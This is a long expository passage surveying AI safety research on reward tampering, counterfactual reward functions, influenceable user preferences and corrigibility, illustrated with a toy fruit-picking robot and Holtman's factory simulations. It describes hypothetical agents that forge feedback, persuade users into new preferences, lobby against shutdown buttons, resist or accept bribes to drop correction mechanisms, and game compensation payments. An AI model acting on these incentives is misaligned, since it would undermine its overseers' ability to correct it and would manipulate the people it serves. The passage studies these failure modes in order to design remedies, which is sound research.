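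The opposite mistake is to ignore genuine feedback. A direct learning agent doesn't learn from an update that it considers uninformative. This is useful when the update is wrong, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent with a bad likelihood may misjudge a good update. If the fruit robot believes that pushes on its arm are accidental bumps, equally likely in either direction, then its belief stays at 0.6 no matter how often the user pushes it towards the pears. The robot would still learn from feedback it considered informative, so it isn't ignoring the pushes to protect its old scores.

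Even an agent with good beliefs may look for information in ways that people dislike. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about their preferences. For the fruit robot, knowing the answer from the start would raise its expected score from 6 to 10, so it would accept a loss of up to 4 to get it. The user's discomfort counts only if the candidate reward functions include it. Uninfluenceable learning prevents the agent from choosing the answer but doesn't limit how forcefully it seeks one.

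What an agent can learn depends on what its data are about. Suppose its only data are reward numbers for its present situation. A high number might mean that the situation is good, or that it is bad and has corrupted the number. Both explanations predict the same data, so even a perfect Bayesian reasoner can't tell them apart, and it may come to prefer corrupted situations without planning to corrupt anything. Everitt and Hutter therefore recommend *decoupled* data, which carry information about situations other than the agent's current one.

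If the device on the fruit robot's basket reports 1 for every fruit, the robot can't tell from those reports whether the device is broken. But if the user said in the kitchen yesterday that they planned to bake an apple pie, the robot can check the reports against that remark. Other kinds of feedback are decoupled in different ways. A person's action in the cooperative game gives information about the futures it leads to, a comparison of two clips concerns past behaviour, and a story can describe situations the agent has never been in.

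An agent can in principle find the true utility function from rich enough decoupled data, even if some of the data are corrupt. Everitt and Hutter take this result from a 2017 paper by Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. The same paper describes an environment in which cooperative inverse reinforcement learning fails to prevent data corruption because the data are not decoupled enough. Everitt and Hutter leave open how rich the data must be, and how a designer could measure this before relying on the agent.

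## Scoring plans with what would have been learned under a fixed policy

A dynamic reward function keeps the agent's objective fixed, but it lets the agent raise its score by influencing the data. The integrated Bayesian remedy works only if the agent and its predictor share one set of beliefs, and such a system is hard to build. Everitt and Hutter propose an alternative, the *counterfactual reward function*, which scores a plan using what the predictor would have learned if a fixed *default policy* had gathered the data. The predictor can then be simple, and can even treat every data entry as accurate, because the data used to score a plan never come from the plan itself.

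### Two simulations for each plan

The agent evaluates a plan as follows:

1. It simulates a complete history h under the plan, including the feedback people would give along the way.
2. It uses everything in h to work out which environment it is probably in. Then it goes back to the first time step and simulates the data d̃ that the default policy would have gathered there.
3. It trains a copy of the predictor on d̃ and scores h with that copy.
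4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the other data that the default policy might have gathered, and averages the scores by probability.

In symbols, the utility function is

u(h) = Σ P(d̃ | h, default) · RP(h | d̃),

where the sum runs over the possible data sets d̃.

Suppose the fruit robot's default policy is to ask the user. If the robot starts picking at once, it collects 10 apples and learns nothing. The user would have answered "apples" with probability 0.6 under the default policy, so each apple scores 0.6 and the plan scores 6. If the robot asks, it gets the same answer it would have gotten under the default policy, so each fruit of the kind the user names scores 1. The robot picks 8 of them, so asking scores 8 whether the user says "apples" or "pears". If the robot writes "apples" into the data itself, the entry is not evidence of what the user would have said, so its 9 apples score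 0.6 each, or 5.4 in total.

The robot therefore asks. The integrated Bayesian robot gave these plans the same scores, but this robot still uses the naive predictor, with which forgery scored 9 under dynamic scoring.

The second step has to use the evidence in h. If the robot ignored the user's actual answer when simulating the default policy, an apple would still score 0.6 after the user said "pears". Asking would then be worth only 8 × 0.6 = 4.8, and the robot would have no reason to ask.

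Everitt and Hutter compare the design to two older proposals. Bostrom suggested putting an AI's goal in a hidden envelope, so that the AI has to reason about what it would read if it could open the envelope. Paul Christiano proposed agents that choose the action a person would approve of after thinking about it for a long time, although most likely nobody will do that thinking.

### Why the agent can have both properties

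The score u(h) depends on the agent's initial belief, the default policy and the procedure for training the predictor, none of which changes as the agent learns. Over time, real events replace the simulated part of h, but any given complete history keeps the same score. The agent therefore has a fixed utility function, so its best plan stays optimal by the proof from the law of total expectation.

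For this to work, the second simulation must start from the first time step. If it started from the present instead and kept all the real data collected so far, an entry that the robot forged in the morning would count as real data in the afternoon. The score of the same history could then change after the forgery, so the robot would no longer be time-consistent.

A TI-considering robot also protects this utility function. Suppose someone offers to replace its default policy with one that never asks. The robot foresees that it would then pick 10 apples at once, which its present function scores at 6, so it would give up as much as 2 units of utility to keep the old default policy, and up to the same amount to keep the user available for questions. Unfortunately, it would protect a badly chosen default policy in the same way.

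### Why forging data gains nothing

To see how the agent's own data drop out, split a complete history into the behaviour b, meaning its actions and observations, and the data d. The predictor scores only b. Let μ stand for a possible environment. Adding up over all the data that a plan π might produce leaves

V(π) = Σ P(μ) · P(b | μ, π) · P(d̃ | μ, default) · RP(b | d̃),

where the sum runs over μ, b and d̃. The plan appears only in P(b | μ, π), the probability of each course of behaviour in each environment. Forging data cannot help unless it changes what the agent does or observes.

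For the fruit robot, asking scores higher than forging because it lets the robot fit its behaviour to the environment. If it asks, it picks apples where the user would say "apples" and pears where the user would say "pears", while forging leads it to pick apples in both environments.

Everitt and Hutter prove the general result as Theorem 29. If two policies produce different data but the same actions and observations, with the same probabilities in every possible environment and under every possible true reward function, then an agent with a counterfactual reward function values them equally, whether it is TI-considering or TI-ignoring. The agent therefore has no direct data-corruption incentive. The probabilities have to match in each environment because the default policy would gather different data in different environments. Everitt and Hutter's other theorems of this kind only require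 the probabilities to match on average across the agent's belief.

Unlike the corruption test, the theorem does not require the predictor to be a Bayesian reasoner. But it does not remove indirect incentives. Like the integrated Bayesian robot, this one would forge the entry if that unlocked a fast enough picking routine. The false entry would not then raise the score of further forgeries, however, because the predictor that scores them is not trained on the real data.

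Everitt and colleagues reach a related conclusion with a causal diagram that contains two copies of most variables, one for what happens and one for what would have happened under the default policy. Their Claim 5 states that the agent's only possible instrumental reason to influence its actual reward function is to make that function more informative about the counterfactual one. The claim covers more than pairs of matched policies, but it needs the three earlier assumptions that the reward function is private, uninformative about how the world responds, and state-based.

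The first assumption matters even though the actual reward function is no longer used to score plans. Suppose again that a neighbour lends a ladder only to robots that prefer pears, and checks by inspecting the reward function. The fruit robot could write "pears" into its data, borrow the ladder and pick 15 apples. This plan scores 9, more than asking would score, so the robot would forge data to mislead the neighbour while pursuing the same goal as before.

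### Choosing the default policy

The default policy determines what the agent can learn. The table shows how the fruit robot would score its three possible first moves under four default policies. The last column shows which fruit it would pick if the user told it "pears" at the start.

| Default policy | Start picking | Ask the user | Write false "apples" | Fruit picked after "pears" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
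| Ask the user | 6 | 8 | 5.4 | Pears |
| Start picking, never meet the user | 6 | 4.8 | 5.4 | Apples |
| Choose one of the three moves at random | 7.33 | 5.87 | 6.6 | Apples |
| Write false "apples" | 10 | 8 | 9 | Apples |

If the default policy never meets the user, it gathers no data, and an apple scores 0.6 whatever the user says. The robot therefore starts picking at once. Its 10 apples are worth 6 to the user on average, compared with 8 if it had asked. It also ignores any answer the user volunteers. The robot is time-consistent and has no reason to forge data, but it no longer learns what to value.

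With the last default policy, the robot gains nothing by forging data because its objective already treats the forgery as true. The design prevents the agent from manipulating its data, but it can't correct manipulation by the default policy. A leading question is a subtler mistake with a similar effect. Suppose the default policy asks one, and half of the users who want pears say "apples" to be polite. An apple then scores 0.8 before the robot has learned anything. Starting at once scores 8, while asking a neutral question first scores 6.4, so the robot starts without asking.

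Suppose the default policy asks the user with probability q and otherwise gathers nothing. Asking then scores 8 × (0.52 + 0.48q), which is more than 6 only if q is above about 0.48. If q is lower, the robot starts picking without asking. If q is below 1/6, the robot keeps picking apples even after the user has told it "pears".

Everitt and Hutter suggest a policy that seeks knowledge, or a random policy combined with *importance sampling*, a technique that simulates the relevant cases more often and corrects for this in the average. The third row shows that a random policy may be a poor choice when it includes harmful actions and seldom reaches the user. Everitt and colleagues want the default policy to influence the reward function as little as possible. In their grid world, the default policy walks to the user and stays there, from which the agent infers that it should collect diamonds.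 Seeking knowledge can conflict with limiting influence, because a policy that actively looks for information is also more likely to influence the people who supply it.

The agent also can't score plans using information it would not have gathered under the default policy. Suppose the fruit robot would ask only "apples or pears?" under that policy, but the user also considers bruised fruit worthless. The robot could ask about bruises and get a clear answer, but the answer wouldn't change any score. Decoupled data reduce this problem, since the predictor can apply them to fruit the robot would never have touched under the default policy.

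### What the design costs

Running the second simulation and training the predictor on its results both take extra computation. Everitt and Hutter note that the agent would in principle have to repeat this at every time step, though more efficient approximations may exist. The pseudo-code in Everitt and colleagues estimates a plan's value from random samples, each with its own simulated future and its own counterfactual reward functions. For the fruit robot, one sample of "start picking" scores either 10 or 0, with a standard deviation of 4.9, so about 96 samples are needed to bring the standard error down to 0.5. Because there are only two possible answers, the robot could average over them directly instead of sampling, but this isn't possible for a large reward model trained on thousands of comparisons.

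The agent may also ignore genuine corrections. Suppose the default policy asks in the morning and then waits beside the user. The user says "apples", and the robot starts picking. At noon the user finds worms throughout the picked apples and asks for pears instead. Under the default policy there would have been no picked apples, so the user would not have made this correction. If the robot has time for 4 more fruits, it picks 4 more apples, worth 4 by its own score and nothing to the user. It would have obeyed a user who switched to pears because of a new recipe, since that would have happened under the default policy too.

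This is a serious weakness, because many useful corrections are reactions to what the agent has done. A designer could choose a default policy that behaves more like the working agent, to provoke similar corrections, but that brings back the risk of influencing people.

Finally, the agent needs a causal model good enough to predict what would have happened. In Everitt and Hutter's formula, only what the agent learns about its environment carries over to the second simulation, and chance events happen again independently. If the fruit robot modelled the user's answer as a random event with a 60 per cent chance of "apples", it would learn nothing from hearing "pears" about the answer under the default policy, and it would keep picking apples. To avoid this, the robot has to model the answer as the result of a lasting preference.

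This is easier in one respect than direct learning, where the designer has to supply the likelihood. A counterfactual agent has to predict what people would tell the predictor, and it can observe what they do tell it. Everitt and colleagues say the agent can learn to make these predictions if the causes of the feedback are stable and work the same way in both simulations. However, the agent optimises what the predictor would have learned, including any mistakes people would have made.

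### When the user's wishes change

All of these results assume that what the user wants stays the same. Everitt and colleagues explicitly limit their analysis to one fixed, intended task. But people change their minds, and an assistant that works with someone for months may be part of the reason they do.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward function, and probabilities for the next state given the current state and action. The dynamic version adds a set of *cognitive states* θ that the user may be in. A cognitive state includes everything that affects the user's judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the agent's action can affect both the next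 state of the world and the next θ.

In this model, the same event can be good by one of the user's reward functions and bad by another. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal by every reward function the user could come to have. In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. At first Bob rates this at −100. Seeing them once makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further showing at +100. Over three steps the ratings add up to +100, although Bob originally wanted never to see them.

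The designer cannot avoid the problem by including θ in the state of the world and using a single reward function that depends on it, because that function must still score an event that Bob rates differently before and after. Scoring the event by his rating at the time gives the same total of +100, and using any other rule requires the designer to choose it.

The integrated Bayesian design also requires a fixed reward function, because its proof assumes that the agent's policy can't change the probability of the true reward function r. If the agent can change what the user wants, P(r | π) may differ from P(r), and the agent can again steer what it learns.

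### Eight ways to score a changing user

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, most of which roughly correspond to methods in earlier work.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Every step by the user's first reward function | Can lock in early wishes |
| Real-time reward | Each step by the user's reward function at that step | Rewards making the user easier to please |
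| Final reward | Every step by the user's last reward function | Ignores objections the user had earlier |
| Natural-shift reward | Each step by the reward functions the user would probably have had without the AI | Gives no credit for helping the user's judgement improve |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only for policies that leave the user's reward functions to develop as they would have without the AI | Often permits only inaction |
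| Myopic reward | The next step only | Misses long-term harm and limits what the agent can do |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one reward function that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which one |
| ParetoUD | Accepts a policy only if no reachable reward function ranks it below doing nothing, then removes any that another accepted policy improves on | Often permits only inaction |

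"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" works out the optimal policies in small examples and finds that every objective either leads to undesirable influence in some case or is too cautious to be practical. A system that optimizes real-time or final reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A system that optimizes initial reward leaves him alone if he starts with his original views, but keeps exposing him to conspiracy theories if he already believes them.

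Another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man named Derek who wants to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. If an assistant motivates him to become one, he comes to dislike it and rates his life at −10 per step. Initial reward favours pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, because his first reward function values being a poet highly. Scoring by a user's original wishes therefore doesn't stop an agent from changing the user.

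Natural-shift reward fails in the same way, since Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave Derek alone, but in most of the examples, constrained real-time reward allows no policy except doing nothing.

### Matching the objectives to the three reward functions

The match with the stationary, dynamic and counterfactual reward functions is close if the predictor accurately learns the user's present wishes. Suppose the fruit robot's user wants apples, and the robot can pick either 10 apples in a day or 20 pears, which hang lower. The robot can also spend a fifth of the day persuading the user to want pears, which leaves time to pick 16. Without persuasion, the user will keep wanting apples.

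| Reward function | Nearest objective | Pick 10 apples | Persuade, then pick 16 pears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Initial reward | 10 | 0 |
| Dynamic, each step scored by the predictor at that step | Real-time reward | 10 | 16 |
| Dynamic, whole history scored by the final predictor | Final reward | 10 | 16 |
| Counterfactual, with inaction as the default policy | Natural-shift reward | 10 | 0 |

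A robot with a dynamic reward function persuades the user. It doesn't have to forge anything, since the user will truthfully say "pears" afterwards.

The stationary and counterfactual functions lead to different behavior if the user would have switched to pears at noon anyway. The counterfactual robot plans for this and picks 5 apples and then 10 pears, for a score of 15. A TI-considering robot with a stationary function still scores the whole day by the morning's wishes. Switching to pears at noon would lower its score by 5 points, so it would give up as many as 5 points to stop the user's change of mind from reaching its predictor. Carroll and colleagues call this kind of entrenchment *reward lock-in*. They warn that retraining the reward model regularly may not fix it, because a person whose wishes the system has locked in may repeat them.

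Natural-shift reward uses the probabilities of the user's cognitive states under inaction. The counterfactual function also uses evidence from the actual history to infer what this particular user would have said, and its default policy can ask questions instead of doing nothing. Both score the agent by the wishes of a user it never influenced, who may no longer exist by the time the agent's plan produces its result.

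Whether that standard is right depends on details missing from the table. The robot might have persuaded the user by lying about the apples, or by offering them their first ripe pear. Both stories fit the table, but many people would object only to the lie. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling Bob's example with a personal trainer who nudges a tired client to exercise. They conclude that the mathematical structure of a problem may not be enough to determine the right objective.

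Time-consistency also can't be used to choose between initial, real-time, final and natural-shift reward. An agent that adopts any one of them at the start and never redefines it has a fixed utility function over whole histories, so it will carry out its plans, including a plan to persuade the user.

### Asking every version of the user to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD as a way to allow beneficial influence without having to define which influence is legitimate. It works well when the user's possible selves partly agree. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all rate staying undecided as the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career.

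The fruit example shows why the method is often so cautious. Suppose each unwanted fruit does the user more harm than a wanted fruit does good, perhaps because it attracts wasps. The user wants apples now, but the robot could persuade them to want pears, so the pear-wanting version of the user also has a veto. That version rejects any basket with too many apples, the present user rejects any with too many pears, and no mixture satisfies both. The robot therefore picks nothing, even though the user will want pears only if the robot persuades them to.

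The same rule can be too permissive when unwanted fruit is worthless rather than harmful. The robot may then pick 20 pears for a user who wants apples, because the user is no worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

### How far ahead the agent should look

A designer might instead limit influence by making the agent plan only a short way ahead. Under real-time reward, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist is worthwhile only from the third step, so an agent that looks one step ahead doesn't do it. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for real-time reward in simple deterministic problems where the user has two possible reward functions and the change from one to the other is permanent. If influencing the user leads to a higher average reward in the long run, every optimal policy does so once the agent looks far enough ahead.

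Changing the horizon prevents some kinds of influence but encourages others. A recommender that looks only one step ahead prefers clickbait, because the click comes at once and the user's disillusionment lowers the reward only later. A recommender that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

### How strong the evidence is

Carroll and colleagues built their examples by hand, which show that each objective can fail but not how often it would with real users. The results also depend on the ratings, since real-time reward would have protected Bob if his initial objection had been strong enough. Carroll and colleagues reply that letting the strength of ratings decide allows one version of Bob to exaggerate his ratings to outvote the other, who could then do the same. This is a good reason to doubt that ratings from different times share a common scale, though it doesn't show that they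 never do.

They also assume that the agent knows the user's reward functions and how these change. In practice it would have to learn both, which makes the problem harder. Several of their objectives, like the counterfactual reward function, also depend on a baseline, such as inaction. For a chatbot, inaction could mean giving no answer, giving a standard answer, or never having existed, and the user's wishes might develop differently in each case.

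## Letting people change the goal of an agent that protects it

The robot with a counterfactual reward function kept picking wormy apples because the user would not have corrected it if it had followed its default policy. A designer who wants an agent to follow actual corrections can have it protect a fixed outer function that refers to an inner one, which people may replace at any time.

Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied an agent with a shutdown button and set five requirements:

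1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press.
4. Any helpers or successors that it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Until a press, it pursues its normal goal.

They could not show that any design met all five requirements, and they called the problem wide open. The second and third are hard to meet together. If the agent gets too little reward for shutting down, it has a reason to keep people from pressing the button, and if it gets too much, it has a reason to press the button itself.

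### Paying for the change

*Utility indifference*, which Armstrong proposed in 2010, sets the reward for a change so that the agent scores the same with or without it. Suppose the user is about to tell the fruit robot which fruit they want, and listening takes no picking time. The robot is TI-considering and has a stationary reward function, so it foresees what it will pick after each answer but scores the whole day with today's predictor. If the user says "apples", the robot will pick 10 apples, worth 6. If the user says "pears", the retrained predictor will make it pick 10 pears, worth 4 by today's scores. The robot expects 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 from listening and 6 from not listening, so it would give up as much as 0.8 to avoid hearing the answer.

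The designer can add a payment that the robot receives only if the user says "pears".

| Payment | Score after "apples" | Score after "pears" | Expected score | Effect on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | Avoids the answer |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 6.4 | Seeks the answer |

With a payment of 3, the robot also gains by talking the user into saying "pears", whatever the user wants.

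Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* shows the same effect in a simulated car factory. At each of 25 steps, the agent can build 10 cars, or build 9 and use the rest of its capacity to lobby. A petrol car earns 2 and an electric car earns 1. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press a button after the sixth step, and from then on each petrol car earns −2. The agent lobbies to delay the button press. If electric cars earn 2 after the press, the agent doesn't lobby, because it still earns as much per car as before. If they earn 2.5, it lobbies for an earlier press.

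Designers would have to set the compensating reward before starting the agent. If people chose it when they pressed the button, the agent could try to influence their choice. Armstrong avoided this by having the agent itself calculate the reward when its goal changes.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies similar ideas to other events that an agent might manipulate. In the paper's example, a robot is supposed to give wristbands to adults at a concert, and it later earns a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. A person checks one attendee in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 for each mistake found. The robot gives everyone a wristband, because even for someone who looks under age, the expected penalty is about 0.007 and the expected reward from the drink is about 0.99.

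One remedy is to reward the robot according to who would have received a wristband if it had checked everyone's ID. This works like a counterfactual reward function, but Armstrong and O'Rourke say it is no use if people want actual control over the agent. Their alternative, the *causal counterfactual*, bases the reward for drinks only on the attendees whom a person has checked. The robot can't predict who will be checked or affect the result, so it does best by serving the people it believes are adults.

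### A container with a replaceable payload

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, turns the payment into part of a complete design. The agent maximises the discounted sum of a *container reward function*, which should stay the same for its whole life. The container uses a *payload reward function*, which authorised people can replace through an input terminal. If i is the present payload, p is the payload one step earlier, and x and x′ are the states of the world before and after the step, then the container's reward is

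R = i(x, x′) + V(p) − V(i).

Here V(p) is the most reward an agent could expect from now on if it always pursued p, and V(i) is the same for i. If nobody has changed the payload, the two values cancel. If somebody has, the difference between the values, called the *balancing term*, is included in the reward once.

When the fruit robot's user says "pears" through the terminal, the new payload gives 1 per pear and nothing per apple. V(p) is 6, from 10 apples at 0.6 each, and V(i) is 10, so the balancing term is 6 − 10 = −4. The robot picks 10 pears and gets a total of 10 − 4 = 6, the same as if the user says "apples". The earlier payment was positive because the old scores still applied to the fruit after the change, whereas here the new payload scores it.

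Without the balancing term, the robot would score 10 after either answer, so it would have a reason to obtain an update. It would have an even stronger reason to obtain a payload worth 1,000 per fruit. With the term, inflating the new payload raises V(i) as much as it raises the later rewards, so the robot gains nothing.

Holtman proves that at every step the agent acts exactly as if it pursued the present payload and that payload would never change. The proof works backwards from an update. After the update, no action can alter its balancing term, so the agent does whatever is best by the new payload. The agent's total from that point is V(i) + V(p) − V(i) = V(p), the same as it would have had without the update, so beforehand it can plan as if no update were coming.

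This result requires the terminal to report the previous payload correctly. Holtman also proves that the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. This second result also requires that the signals inside the agent's core affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions.

He tested the design in the car factory at eight levels of lobbying power, which is the number of steps one act of lobbying delays the update. An agent without the balancing term lobbied at every level above zero, and at the two highest levels people never made the update. The agent with the term never lobbied, and it switched to electric cars as soon as people changed its payload. Both agents knew exactly how their world worked and planned perfectly, so the runs are a test of the design's logic but don't show whether a trained system would behave this way.

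Of the fruit robot's three original first moves, picking at once now scores 6, asking 4.8 and forging 5.4. The balancing term removes the gain from both forging and asking, so the robot picks at once. A counterfactual robot whose default policy never meets the user gets the same scores, but it would ignore the word "pears", while this robot obeys it. This design makes the robot accept corrections, but people have to offer them without being asked.

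### What the agent protects

The offer test gives different results for the container and the payload. Suppose the user's free answer is on its way, and someone proposes one of three changes to a TI-considering robot.

| Proposed change | Score without it | Score with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the payload through the terminal | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Cut the terminal's cable, so that no update arrives | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
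| Install code that ignores updates | 6 | 2 | Avoids it |

With the new code, the robot would pick 10 apples whatever the user said. If the user said "apples", its current container would still score this as 6. If the user said "pears", the apples would score 0 and the balancing term would be −4, for a total of −4. The average is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × (−4) = 2, so the robot would give up as much as 4 to remain an agent that obeys updates.

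In this sense the agent is both correctable and utility-preserving, because it lets people replace the payload and protects the container that makes it follow the replacement. A plain TI-ignoring agent would also let people replace its reward function, but it would be equally indifferent to code that made it ignore them.

The 2019 paper proves a similar result for the stop button. If there is any chance that someone will press the button, the agent has an incentive to protect the part of its reward function that applies afterwards. Soares and colleagues had found no such incentive in the design they studied. Holtman attributes this partly to their model, which puts the utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it.

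However, a large enough bribe can make the agent give up this protection. In one simulation, a creature called the Bribal Cat offered the agent extra petrol cars to remove its balancing term. The agent refused 4 cars but accepted 6, and its successor then lobbied against the button press. The successor did little harm by the original container's standard, because it still built cars and wasted only some of its capacity on lobbying.

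With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, the agent required more cars in exchange for a change, refusing 5,004 and accepting 5,006. But Holtman warns that an agent with a very large penalty may devote many resources to guarding against unlikely accidents, such as a meteorite strike. It also becomes easier to blackmail, because it would be worth giving in to even a barely credible threat to its reward function.

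A designer could instead rank obedience above any amount of ordinary reward, so that the agent wouldn't disobey to make any number of extra cars. This wouldn't help against an attacker who rewrites the agent by force. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary rewritten agent will always accept corrections, since that would require predicting everything an arbitrary program might do. However, checking its behaviour over a fixed number of steps is possible in principle.

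### Which plans stay consistent

If the agent's model of the world is fixed, the container gives each complete history the same score at every step. The proof for fixed utility functions then applies, so the agent's best plan stays optimal. The fruit robot's plan is to pick apples and switch to pears if the user says "pears". After the user says this, keeping to the plan scores 10 − 4 = 6, while continuing with apples scores 0 − 4 = −4, so the robot passes the test.

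The agent fails the time-consistency test if the tester uses the payload instead. The best plan under the morning's payload is to pick apples whatever the user says. After the user says "pears", the new payload scores that plan at 0 and picking pears at 10. The agent is therefore time-consistent when judged by the container but not when judged by the payload, which is the part that describes what people want.

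This can waste people's resources. In another version of the factory, the agent can stop production for one step to install machinery that raises output from 10 petrol cars per step to 16. An agent without the balancing term does this only if it will make up the lost production before the update. Holtman's agent can predict the update perfectly but plans as if it won't happen, so it installs the machinery even at step six, immediately before the update, and never uses it.

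Holtman calls this *bureaucratic blindness*. He compares it to a government agency that keeps granting solar panel subsidies under the old policy until the day it changes, even if its staff know the grants are failing. The blindness is also useful, because an agency that plans as if its budget were permanent has no reason to spend any of it on lobbying.

The fruit robot has the same fault. Suppose it knows that the user is about to say "pears", and it can fetch a tool that works only on apples, which takes as long as picking three fruits. With the tool, it could pick 14 apples in the remaining time. Under the present payload these are worth 8.4, compared with 6 without the tool, so it fetches the tool. Then the user says "pears", and the robot has time to pick only 7 pears instead of 10.

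Consistency at the level of the container is also harder to guarantee once the agent learns how the world works. Holtman describes a learning version of the agent that calculates its balancing terms with its latest model of the world. As the model changes, the same update may get a different balancing term, so the container may score the same history differently. The agent also plans a fixed number of steps ahead, which breaks Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistent discounting. Holtman proves that this version is indifferent to the terminal's signals from the moment people switch it on, but that doesn't make its plans time-consistent.

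### Incentives that remain

An agent that doesn't care whether updates arrive has no reason to maintain the channel that delivers them. If repairing the terminal takes as long as picking one fruit, the repair would lower the robot's score from 6 to 5.4, so the robot leaves the terminal broken. If it could use the terminal's parts to mend its arm and pick 11 apples, it would score 6.6, so it would take the terminal apart. In the factory, the agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it cut that step's output by 1 per cent, but pressed or disabled it when doing so raised output by 1 per cent.

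Holtman's main remedy is to make interference harder. For example, the agent's core could continue with its present goal only while it receives regular messages signed with a secret key. If the messages stop, the core treats this as a button press, so the agent can no longer keep its old goal by cutting the channel.

The agent may also neglect equipment it will need only after an update. In one run, the machinery for electric cars was going to fail at step ten unless the agent gave up one car at step three. The agent with the balancing term let the machinery fail and built nothing afterwards. Holtman fixed this with a penalty that applies whenever the agent could no longer earn at least 5 under the new reward function. His 2020 paper extends the penalty to a set of possible payloads, which would keep the factory flexible enough for goals nobody has chosen yet.

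Helpers cause a similar problem. The factory agent could build a second assembly line run by a helper. A helper that obeyed stop signals took the same resources to build as one that didn't, and the agent was indifferent between them. Adding the penalty made it choose the one that obeyed. But the penalty wouldn't cover a helper that makes only petrol engines, because the reward function counts complete cars. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer helpers they can stop, because an agent's own subgoals may change, but he does not prove this.

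The size of the payment also depends on where the calculation starts. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that pays the agent what it would expect to earn from the point where it reaches the button. Suppose the user will change the fruit robot's scores if they meet, and meeting takes as long as picking one fruit. The payment raises the robot's total to the value of 9 apples, or 5.4, but avoiding the user takes no extra time and gives it 6, so the robot takes the detour. Paying what the robot would have earned by avoiding the meeting would remove this incentive. Holtman's balancing term has the same limitation as the naive version, because it compensates for the change of payload but not for what the agent loses by going to the terminal.

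Soares and colleagues considered a payment that compares what the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button with what it would expect if somebody did. They saw that an agent could exploit this by gambling. Suppose the fruit robot has a 0.3 chance of picking 20 apples and otherwise picks none. Before picking, it builds an arm that presses the button if it gets no apples. The button then stays unpressed only when the robot picks 20 apples, so when it picks none, it is compensated for 20. It scores the gamble at 12, although the apples are worth only 3.6 on average.

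In Holtman's simulations, an agent with this compensation took such a gamble at every probability tested, from 0.3 to 0.7. Holtman's own balancing term is calculated from the situation at the press, after the loss. With it, the agent refused the gamble at 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.6 and above, it gambled and caused a press whenever it lost, because building the arm did not reduce its utility. This breaks the third requirement, so the designer again has to make interference reduce the agent's utility.

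Another problem, *virtual self-sabotage*, arises if something outside the agent can detect which reward function is in its core. To calculate V(i), the 2019 agent imagines a future in which its core contains only the new reward function, but its real core contains the whole container. Suppose the fruit robot builds a device that detects this difference and jams pear-picking only in the imagined future. V(i) might fall from 10 to 4, which would change the balancing term from −4 to +2. The real robot would still pick 10 pears, so its total would be 12 and it would have a reason to seek the update. In the factory simulation, the agent built such a device and then lobbied for an earlier press. Holtman's revised balancing term keeps the real container in the core in both imagined futures, so the device has no difference to detect.

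An incentive to lobby can remain even when the proofs hold. In Holtman's second factory world, people attack the petrol machinery if the agent keeps building petrol cars after an update. The real agent would obey, so no attack would happen. But V(p) is the value of an agent that ignores the update, and the attack lowers that value. The fruit robot would have the same problem if the user took away its ladder for disobeying, leaving it time to pick only 7 apples. V(p) would be 4.2 instead of 6, so the robot would lose 1.8 by receiving the update.

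In the simulations, Holtman's agent lobbied when its lobbying power was between 0.4 and 0.8, but not when it was 0.3 or below, or 1 or above. A powerful agent can postpone the imagined attack by lobbying within the imagined future, so V(p) falls less. Holtman finds this encouraging, but the result comes from one small simulated world, and he is unsure whether designers can ever completely remove the remaining incentive in practice.

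### Ignoring only changes to the learning process

Everitt and colleagues combine learning and correction differently. Their agent uses direct learning or a counterfactual reward function, so it plans for the ordinary feedback it expects. But it is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process itself, so it plans as if the present process will continue to guide its actions. If the learning causes trouble, the user can make the process always return the currently installed reward function. The agent then becomes a plain TI-ignoring agent with a stationary reward function.

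This would help the user with the wormy apples, whose request for pears changed only the installed predictor. The user can switch the counterfactual robot to that predictor, and it will then pick 4 pears in the time left. A TI-considering robot would give up as much as 4 to prevent the switch. A robot with the combined design expects to pick 4 apples either way, so it would give up nothing to prevent it.

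The robot is time-consistent as long as nobody changes its learning process, because its objective stays fixed while data arrive. When someone does change it, the robot fails the time-consistency test, because under the new objective the old plan is worth 0 and picking pears is worth 4. The robot also has no reason to protect the learning process, so it is as indifferent to a hacker's change as to the user's. Everitt and colleagues base the proposal on the same reasoning as for plain TI-ignoring agents, and that reasoning requires the reward function to be private and state-based.

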